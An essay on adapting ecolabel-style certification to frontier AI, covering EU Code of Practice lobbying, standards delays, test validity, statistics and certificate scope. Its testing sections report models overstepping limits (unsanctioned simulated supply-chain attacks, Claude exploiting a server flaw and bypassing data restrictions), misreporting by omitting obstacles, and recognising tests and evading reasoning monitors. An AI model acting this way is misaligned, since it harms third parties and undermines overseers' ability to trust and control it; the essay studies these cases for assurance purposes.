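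The consultation was large but rushed. In the second draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs explained that they had focused mainly on clarifications and added detail because so little time had passed since the first. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. The Joint Research Centre spent ten months answering some 700 comments about detergent, so it is hard to see how 13 people could have given 1,600 responses similar attention in much less time.

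Some participants also had better access than others. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that AI developers had their own workshops with the chairs. About 15 American companies were invited, nearly half of the total. Around 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the group's sources, never received the minutes they had been promised. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

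*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a European Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the third draft, which mentions provider workshops as well as working groups. Private meetings aren't necessarily improper, since developers may need to discuss confidential details, and the Joint Research Centre also offered individual calls about detergents. But the chairs could have published a summary of each workshop so other participants could respond to what the companies said.

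It is less clear how much the companies changed the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue that considering the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional for developers. The third draft made it optional. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes eight current and former members of the European Parliament calling such changes "dangerous, undemocratic". The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but the chairs might have found the companies' argument convincing on its merits. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that other participants praised the process as inclusive but complained that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

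The contractors who helped run the process also had ties to the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Wavestone, the lead contractor, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Accenture owned a second contractor, and several large technology companies were paying members of a third. Sources told the group that the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. The contractors should still have disclosed them publicly, because someone who summarises 1,600 responses can influence which ones the drafters notice.

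The Code had 29 signatories by early 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. Meta had not signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code.

### The European standards committee

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, formed a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write AI standards. Most of its experts join through national standards bodies, though European groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can also take part. Its main task is to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so it isn't writing criteria for frontier models. It still shows what happens when a formal committee tries to keep up with AI.

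JTC 21 has repeatedly missed its deadlines. Its original date of April 2025 slipped to August 2026, with delivery then projected for the second half of that year, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how a small group of already active experts would finish six delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, the committee could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. ETUC's newsletter for trade unionists, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), reports that the boards had also postponed most unrelated proposals for new standards.

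The organisations called this an exceptional and temporary measure, and each draft still had to go through public consultation. But anyone who finds a mistake wants it fixed before companies rely on the standard. If Nordic Ecolabelling had worked this way, it would have published its mistaken impurity limit and corrected it in a later edition.

The first standard to come into use under the AI Act covers quality management. It went through a formal vote, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports closed in June 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 publications from JTC 21 so far and 35 more in development, including the standard on risk management.

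Outsiders can't easily find out who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission said it had no documents showing them. The group complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it monitors the committee and checks every standard before giving it legal effect. That check may catch a standard that conflicts with the law, but it doesn't reveal whose employees proposed a particular clause. An AI certification programme could avoid this problem by publishing each expert's employer and funding.

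### What if a criterion is too dangerous to publish?

Ecolabel programmes already handle confidential information. The Joint Research Centre let companies send it by email instead of through the usual comment system. The secret usually belongs to a manufacturer, though, and everyone can still read the criterion and the test. With AI, the test itself may have to stay secret. If a criterion requires that a model not help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a good test might include questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail. Publishing those questions with their answers would tell amateurs what they need to know. Developers could also train their models on published questions, so that the models passed without becoming any safer.

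One answer is to consult publicly on the goal and keep the questions confidential, as examination boards do. For the virus test, the operator could publish:

- the kinds of help that count as dangerous and the type of attacker it has in mind;
- the pass mark, unless it would reveal something useful to an attacker;
- the number of questions, the method for grading answers, and the qualifications of the people who wrote them;
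- some harmless questions of similar difficulty.

A small panel with security clearance could then check whether the secret questions matched the public goal. Some panel members should come from outside both the AI industry and the body that wrote the questions. The panel could publish its conclusion and any disagreements, and release old questions once they were no longer dangerous.

This would preserve most of the public's say over which risks matter, but it would not fully satisfy ISO 14024's requirement that interested parties have adequate access to the details behind the criteria. A biologist without clearance might never get the chance to point out that a question is badly framed. The operator should therefore keep secret only what could help an attacker or let a developer cheat. A rule about how long to keep test records, for example, needs no secrecy.

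### What if only the developers understand the subject?

A laboratory can buy detergent and test it without the manufacturer's help. When a criterion covers unreleased AI models, the developer may have the only relevant data and employ many of the people who can interpret it. If the developer says that a proposed limit is impossible to meet, the certification scheme's operator may have no way to check.

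The operator could disregard such a claim unless the developer supplied the data behind it. When companies asked the Joint Research Centre to widen the detergent criteria, it similarly told them it needed a strong supporting case. A government institute or an evaluator that doesn't work for the developer could review confidential data, and the operator could publish a summary of the findings. These reviews would add to the demand for a small number of experts, but checking a few disputed claims takes much less time than auditing every developer.

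Some criteria don't require expertise in AI. Doctors can say what mistakes would make a medical chatbot unsafe, and security staff at a power company know which cyberattacks would do it the most damage. Manheim and colleagues want both the people who benefit from AI systems and the people harmed by them to help decide what auditors examine. Although these groups probably can't design a test that detects when a model is hiding its abilities, they can help decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision is partly a question of values and shouldn't be left to the developers' engineers.

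### How quickly would the criteria go out of date?

Ecolabel criteria often last much longer than planned. According to the EU Ecolabel office in Germany, the European Commission extended its 2014 criteria for mattresses in December 2025, keeping them in force until the end of 2030. One reason, according to the decision as quoted by Europalov, was to allow enough time to finish revising them.

AI changes much faster. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. If that pace continued, the number of doublings in a review cycle would be its length in months divided by 3.6:

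| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | about 13 | about 10,000 times |
| 2 years | about 7 | about 100 times |
| 1 year | about 3 | about 10 times |

These figures are only illustrative, because progress could slow down or speed up and METR's measure mostly covers software tasks. A longer time horizon also doesn't make every criterion obsolete. A rule that developers must record every test run would still make sense after 13 doublings, but a test of whether a model can carry out a one-hour cyberattack might be useless after three, because every new model could do it.

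Manheim and colleagues give an example of how a test can miss a new danger. Early language models only produced text, so auditors did not test whether they could carry out long projects. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model so they could pursue a multi-step plan. The underlying model had not changed, but testing it alone no longer covered what people could do with it.

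### Standing boards and shorter reviews

Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards for AI are "actively harmful" because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would update the standards as the technology changed. They compare it with the bodies that set accounting rules and regulate medicines. The board would also have auditors examine how a developer works, from collecting training data to monitoring released models, as well as test the finished product.

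One proposal for making criteria last longer is to have the developer write down, before training a model, what it expects the model to be able to do. An auditor would later compare these predictions with the test results. The requirement could stay the same as models improved, because each new model would come with its own predictions. A developer might predict very high abilities so that the test results would not exceed them, but it would then have to explain why its safeguards were strong enough for such a model.

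A permanent board could act faster than a committee that meets a few times a year. It could hire staff, see confidential results and learn from each audit. But even an outdated standard for record-keeping is better than none, so the claim that fixed standards are harmful goes too far. A new board could also add to the clutter that Manheim and colleagues complain about unless governments and large buyers agreed to use its standards. Manheim and colleagues also acknowledge that industries can capture regulators, as has happened with medicines. Developers could lobby the same board year after year, so it would need at least the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to auditors.

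Shorter review periods are simpler to arrange. The AI Office will review the EU Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and may propose a streamlined process for updates. A yearly review seems feasible for a narrow set of criteria. Nordic Ecolabelling took less than six months from opening its consultation to publishing its answers, though it received only nine responses. An AI consultation would attract far more, and campaign groups that struggled to follow the EU Code would find a yearly process even harder. The operator would have to fund their participation or accept that companies would write most of the comments.

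A better plan would be to review some parts of the criteria more often than others. The operator could hold a full public consultation on the goals every few years and on the developers' procedures once a year. A standing board could replace test questions every few months, following rules that the public had already commented on. If a new danger appeared, the board could adopt a temporary criterion at once and consult the public afterwards. The criterion would lapse after six months unless it survived the consultation.

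The board could then make a certificate easier to get by choosing easier questions. To guard against this, it could give the same model both the old and new tests and publish both scores. If the model failed the old test but passed the new one, the board would have to explain why.

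## Are there AI safety tests a certifier could rely on?

Before an ecolabel programme takes on a new product category, ISO recommends checking whether test methods for it already exist. Laboratories have tests that can show a frontier AI model is dangerous, for example by letting it break into a simulated company network. Showing that a model is safe is much harder for them, and they have only begun to check whether different laboratories get the same results.

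### Where AI tests fall in the order of preference

The earlier editions of ISO 14024 prefer ISO and IEC standards to any other method and put a manufacturer's own evidence last. Most AI safety tests belong near the bottom of that order:

| Step | What exists for AI safety claims |
|---|---|
| ISO and IEC standards | A 2022 specification for measuring how well a model sorts things into classes, but apparently no test for dangerous abilities |
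| Other international standards | Apparently none for frontier models, though government institutes are developing shared methods |
| Regional and national standards | European standards for high-risk uses of AI, which don't cover frontier dangers |
| Other repeatable and reproducible methods | Potentially, the tests that institutes, researchers and specialist companies have built |
| Manufacturer's evidence | Developers' own test results and internal records |

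ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification, could help certifiers test the filters that some developers use to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Two laboratories could use it to calculate a filter's error rate in the same way, but someone would still have to choose the test requests.

Official guidance is more advanced on running tests safely than on scoring them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes voluntary advice that US agencies published in October on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which laboratories test models. A certifier could use that advice to inspect a laboratory, but would need something else to judge the test results.

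Some questions have no external test, so auditors must interpret what the developer shows them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. A second auditor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

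To qualify for the fourth step, a test needs evidence that its results are repeatable and reproducible, even if a good laboratory invented it. A certifier of safety claims would also have to check that the test is valid, meaning that its result reflects the danger the certificate is about, and that there is a good reason for the chosen pass mark.

### Running the same test twice

If a laboratory measures the solvent in the same tin of paint twice, any difference between the results comes from the measurement. An AI model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail at it on the next.

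*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how much results varied between attempts when an international network of government AI institutes tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, two models attempted each of 79 hacking puzzles from a public benchmark ten times. One model solved 57% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so for 49%.

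A fairly simple remedy for this problem is to repeat the test and average the results. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each puzzle and then levelled off, so a standard could reasonably require five. The standard would also have to define success. If a model solves a puzzle once in ten attempts, its average score is 10%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

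Long tests are harder to repeat because each run costs more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed one range in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier version. The newer version also beat a range that no model had passed before, but its doubled success rate on the first range could be due to chance. If both versions had about a 45% chance of completing that range on each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons.

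### Prompts, tools and effort

A laboratory testing an AI model has to make choices that have no equivalent in paint testing. It writes the model's instructions, supplies the tools, decides how long the model may work and sets the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is.

The joint exercise varied these settings one at a time. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the puzzles by about 39%, while the other was much less sensitive. Asking the first model to reason in more detail lowered its success rate from 67.5% to 62%. When the institutes analysed all the results together, though, they found no significant effect from changing the instructions or removing a single tool. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. These results suggest that some settings matter too little to need tight rules in a standard.

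It is harder to standardise how many tokens a model may use in a test. In the joint exercise, both models stopped improving before they had used a million tokens. Claude Mythos was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A standard based on the weaker models might have set the limit at a million tokens and badly underestimated what Mythos could do. A better standard would require the laboratory to keep raising the token limit until the score stops rising, and to publish the limit it reached if it runs out of money first.

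### Do different laboratories agree?

Two laboratories may grade the same model differently on the same tasks. The other half of the joint exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI models and several human annotators graded the agents' behaviour. The AI graders disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some agents started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed them for going along with part of the request, but some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished it.

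The human annotators also disagreed with one another about whether some tasks were malicious, such as one that involved unblocking a website. Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous cases before testing starts. Writing these decisions down would make a test easier for another laboratory to reproduce.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents would leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and agreed beforehand on the agents' main features. They described methods for testing agents as "still a developing space". Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* adds that both sides learned how to run an exercise with several parties, which standards bodies would need to do on a larger scale.

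When laboratories use their own tests, their results can be almost impossible to compare. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest cyber range in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the laboratory Irregular, reports that the same model solved 63% of Irregular's Easy challenges, 30% of its Medium ones, 39% of its Hard ones and none of its Elite ones. These results don't contradict each other, because attacking a simulated network is a different task from finding new flaws in real products. But a buyer who saw only one set would get a very different impression from a buyer who saw only the other. The model also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a certificate couldn't rely on the difficulty labels.

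### Two laboratories and one pass mark

Suppose a criterion requires a model to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with a certain kind of attack. Two laboratories each send the model 400 requests. All the figures are invented.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 385 of 400 | 375 of 400 |
| Score | 96.25% | 93.75% |
| Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) | 94.4% to 98.1% | 91.4% to 96.1% |
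| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both ranges include 95%, so neither laboratory has shown whether the model's true refusal rate is above or below that threshold. Even if the laboratories used identical methods, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. Combining the results doesn't help, because 760 refusals out of 800 is exactly 95%.

If each laboratory had sent 4,000 requests and its percentage had stayed the same, chance could hardly explain the gap. The laboratories would then have to look for a difference in method, such as the wording of the requests or how they graded partial refusals.

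The programme could protect itself by requiring a margin above the pass mark. A model would have to refuse at least 388 of 400 requests (97%) before a laboratory could be 95% confident that the model's true refusal rate is above the pass mark. Neither result in the table meets this requirement.

Without a margin, a developer could repeat a test until its model passed by chance. A model that refuses 94% of these requests has nearly a one-in-four chance of scoring 95% or better in a test of 400. If its developer hired three laboratories and submitted only the best result, the model's chance of passing would be about 55%. The certifier should therefore require developers to register each test in advance and submit every result.

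### Does the test measure the danger?

Agreement between laboratories isn't enough, because they might all be running the same faulty test. In the joint exercise, the instructions for one hacking puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The models could still have solved some of the affected puzzles another way, but such faults can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

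A fault can also make a test easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access than AISI had intended, which may have made the test easier. They still had to find their own way through the network, and the result is still alarming. A comparison between models can still be valid after this kind of mistake if they all had the same advantage, but a fixed pass mark is unreliable because a laboratory without the error might have recorded a different result.

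Cyber ranges also leave out some of the difficulties of a real attack. UK AISI says its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. That was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do. A certificate would have to state which of these the laboratory had tested.

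Some scores combine safety and competence. In the fraud and leakage tests, an agent with a harmless but risky task failed if it leaked private data, refused the task or couldn't get its tools to work. Agents botched about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. One of the two models passed about 46% of all its tests on average, but that figure doesn't show how often it put anyone's data at risk. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting the pass rate for each type of situation separately, and a certifier should insist on this.

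### When a test becomes training material

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, a problem that doesn't arise when a certifier tests paint for an ecolabel.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software bugs, lost its value partly because models had seen some of its problems in training, as OpenAI said in February 2026. OpenAI had also audited part of the benchmark and found that many of its automatic checks rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). The benchmark tests coding, but problems from any published safety test could also end up in training data. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look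 more dangerous than it is, while a model trained on a published refusal test could learn to refuse the requests in it and still answer other dangerous ones.

Adding new questions to a test helps for a while. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on that model's results, reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Part of the gap may come from leaked answers, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Either way, a certifier would have learned very little from the old version, because it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

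Replacing tests that have become too easy also gets more expensive as models improve. METR's paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The best public models can now do some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To build a harder test on the same scale, METR has to find people willing to spend even longer on each task.

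AI can't yet do much of this work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models have improved fastest on work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. A program can also check whether a model stole a password, but many safety questions, such as whether a model gave someone advice good enough to be dangerous, are hard to check automatically.

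### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In the joint exercise, the agents seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation in at least two of the 156 English tasks for one model and at least five for the other. The institutes attributed many of these cases to unrealistic tools. The figures include only cases in which the agent revealed that it had noticed, so they would miss any in which it noticed without revealing it.

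Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. That evasion matters because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to tell whether it has recognised a test.

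The joint exercise suggests that a model can behave worse in a test than in real use, though people usually worry about the opposite. One agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation and warning about responsible use. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. A certifier therefore can't simply assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests and adjust the results accordingly.

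In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had no permission to attack. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could not harm anyone. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This finding is plausible because similar incidents had already happened on real systems, but the rate in the simulation may not match the rate outside it.

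In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. European regulators later added tests on the open road. Laboratories could similarly make AI tests more realistic, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. Such a comparison works for common behaviour such as leaking an email address, but works badly for rare and severe dangers, because a certifier can't wait for a real attack to find out whether the test was right. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

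### How many trials would rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a laboratory sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The laboratory can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

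A 1% failure rate may still be far too high. If people send the model 100,000 such requests a month, it would answer about 1,000 of them. Reducing that to about one a month would require a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and a certifier would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

Single questions are cheap enough to make this possible. Long tasks are a different matter. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price the bill would grow as follows:

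| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about $50 million |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will get after release. Three hundred rewordings of one question don't count as 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse most of the others. Attackers also look for a wording that works and then reuse it, so a single weakness that the laboratory missed could make the calculated rate meaningless.

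It takes far fewer trials to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. That is enough to justify a warning, because it gives 95% confidence that the model's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. If the model had failed all 12 times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22% at the same confidence level, so a certifier would need many more runs before certifying it as safe.

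### Who decides what counts as a pass?

Developers often describe their thresholds in words. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The definition leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how strong their defences have to be.

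OpenAI used its judgement to deal with this. SiliconANGLE reports that the company reviewed test results and expert assessments of GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. A company deciding how to protect a model can sensibly treat doubt as a reason for caution, but a certifier has to reach a decision that others could check. ISO 14024 therefore requires an objectively assessable value for each criterion. A yes or no would be acceptable, but only if assessors could agree on how to answer.

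Ecolabel programmes can set their limits by comparing products on the market. ISO requires them to analyse the range and variability of data for actual products, so that the criteria reflect real differences. This method won't work for severe AI risks, which need an absolute threshold, and there are only a few frontier models to compare.

It would be better to base the pass mark on what the safeguard is meant to stop. A model that just meets the invented 95% mark answers one dangerous request in 20. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. If the model refuses 99% of requests, the attacker needs 69 attempts for the same chance. A 99% mark might therefore be good enough for a developer that bans suspicious accounts after ten attempts, as long as attackers can't easily open new ones. If the developer never bans anyone,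 the same mark would only slow attackers down. So the operator can't justify a pass mark by looking at the model alone.

### The case for starting with imperfect tests

Some AI tests are already fairly well specified. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It grades chatbots on about 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, with a separate public set for practice. Most of its grades compare a chatbot with reference models, so it is better suited to an ecolabel-style ranking than to supporting a claim about severe danger.

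Laboratories are also starting to share their tools. In the joint exercise, testers ran one of the hacking benchmarks with software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, and analysed the results with a statistical method from AISI. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an earlier exercise by the same network, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The later exercise added a second AI grader and hid the AI grades from the human annotators to avoid influencing them. Standards bodies could turn lessons like these into written procedures.

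To work with imperfect methods, Brundage and colleagues also propose telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four assurance levels and put the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Displaying the level on a certificate would be more honest than issuing a plain seal, although many buyers would probably look only at the seal.

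Supporters of early certification can also point out that ecolabels didn't wait for perfect tests. The Blue Angel began with only six product groups, and the order of preference for test methods allows manufacturers' evidence because better methods aren't always available. Even an established label like Energy Star ran into trouble when companies disagreed about how to test LG's refrigerators. Certifying products gives laboratories a reason to improve their methods, and they can learn what to fix from the programme's mistakes.

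This is a good argument for certifying claims where an error would be tolerable and someone would probably notice it. A refrigerator that uses more electricity than its label suggests costs its owner a little more, and a competitor may complain. But if a certifier wrongly confirms that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, the first sign of the mistake could be an attack. For such claims, the operator should be willing to end its feasibility study by deciding not to offer a certificate.

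## What would an AI certificate cover, and how long would it stay true?

An ecolabel licence covers a named product, and its holder must report relevant changes. This works for a product like paint, which stays much the same after it leaves the factory. AI products are less stable, because a developer can rewrite a model's instructions or loosen a filter overnight, and customers may not notice. A certifier would have to specify exactly what it had certified and which changes would end the certificate.

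### Weights, configuration, service or company?

ISO defines a product as "any goods or service". That is broad enough to include AI, but it doesn't settle where an AI product begins and ends. A certificate could cover any of four things (the example claims are invented):

| Unit | What it includes | Example claim | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | "Even without safeguards, this model can't help an amateur make a pathogen" | Further training, or better tools |
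| Configured model | The weights plus instructions, filters and tools | "This agent tells users when something blocks its work" | A change to any of these parts |
| Deployed service | The configured model plus user accounts, monitoring and bans | "We ban people who keep asking for help with attacks" | Weaker monitoring, or a new way to get access |
| Whole company | Procedures, security, staff and models that only staff use | "We test every model before our staff use it" | A new policy, or failure to follow the old one |

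The natural choice for an open-weight model is to certify the weights alone, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its filters. The weights also matter for a closed model that might be stolen. But most customers use a closed model only with its safeguards in place, so testing the weights alone would give them little information about the product they use.

### How instructions can change a result

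OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

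One laboratory could therefore test GPT-6.2 Astra inside Codex and correctly pass it, while another tested the same weights without Codex's instructions and correctly failed them. A certificate for Codex would also be a poor guide for a company that built its own coding agent on the model with its own instructions.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) distinguishes safety training, which changes the model, from protections in the product, such as running the agent in a sandbox. A certifier could use the same division to state which protections an audit result depends on.

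### A dispute over election answers

McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes how chatbots answered questions before the US midterm elections. One of the tests, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered seven AI services. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as were about one in three of Claude's.

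Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their software. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Configuration may therefore not explain the errors, and the Codex case is better evidence that configuration matters. But if a certificate for "Claude" hadn't named the interface, readers couldn't have told whether it applied to the disputed answers.

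Anthropic treats its website and its API differently. In an older account of its election safeguards, it listed prompt changes for the website and audits of customers' uses for the API. It told NPR that it had recently updated the website's default instructions to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. A test done before that update might not describe how Claude behaves on the website after it.

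Anthropic's own election tests sound much more reassuring. The company used more than 600 prompts and found that two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when asked about the midterms. This measured whether the models looked for current information, not whether their answers were right, so both results could be accurate.

A chatbot's answer can also change as a conversation continues. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all five declined at first. After NPR said the user was in a hurry, four of them produced lists for fictional liberal and conservative voters. A certificate confirming that a chatbot refuses such requests would have to state how many times the tester asked.

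### Too many configurations to test

Even the computers that run a model may need checking. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which recounts an investigation into Codex, describes a suspected problem that the team had not seen in its own use or its main product metrics. It sets out a plan to link users' feedback to particular hardware and to put all employees on the same setup as outside customers. If staff use a different setup from customers, the staff's experience is weak evidence about the product on sale.

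Comparisons between models can also involve different configurations. OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that an earlier model, "without production safeguards", had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear from OpenAI's sentence whether GPT-6 Astra had safeguards in the test. A certifier would need to state whether each model had them before a buyer could tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

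Testing every configuration of a model would be expensive. Suppose a developer offers one model through an app, a coding agent and an API, with four settings for reasoning time and with web search on or off. That makes 24 configurations. If each cost $50,000 to test, testing them all would cost $1.2 million, and the results could be out of date the next day if the developer changed something.

A certifier could save money by testing only the configuration most likely to fail. For a claim about refusing dangerous requests, that might be the API with the fewest filters. If that version passes, versions with more filters probably will too. The shortcut fails if an added feature creates new risks. For example, web search might help a model get election dates right but also help an attacker find a missing step in a dangerous procedure.

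### The case for certifying the company

Ecolabel criteria cover stages of a product's life that buyers never see, such as manufacturing. For AI, the equivalent stages include training and the period when only the developer's staff can use a model. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole organisation, including internal use of AI, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

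A certificate for Anthropic's public service would not have covered some recent incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but the people who ran these sites had not agreed to take part in a test.

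OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the company's controls for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These claims concern the company's procedures and equipment, so they do not belong in a certificate for a single model.

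A company certificate doesn't rule out a bad model, because a developer with good procedures can still release one. It also doesn't help customers choose between two models from the same developer. An AI scheme would probably need both company and model certificates. It would make sense to require the company certificate first, because the certifier of a model needs some assurance that the developer keeps honest records and reports changes.

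### What Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

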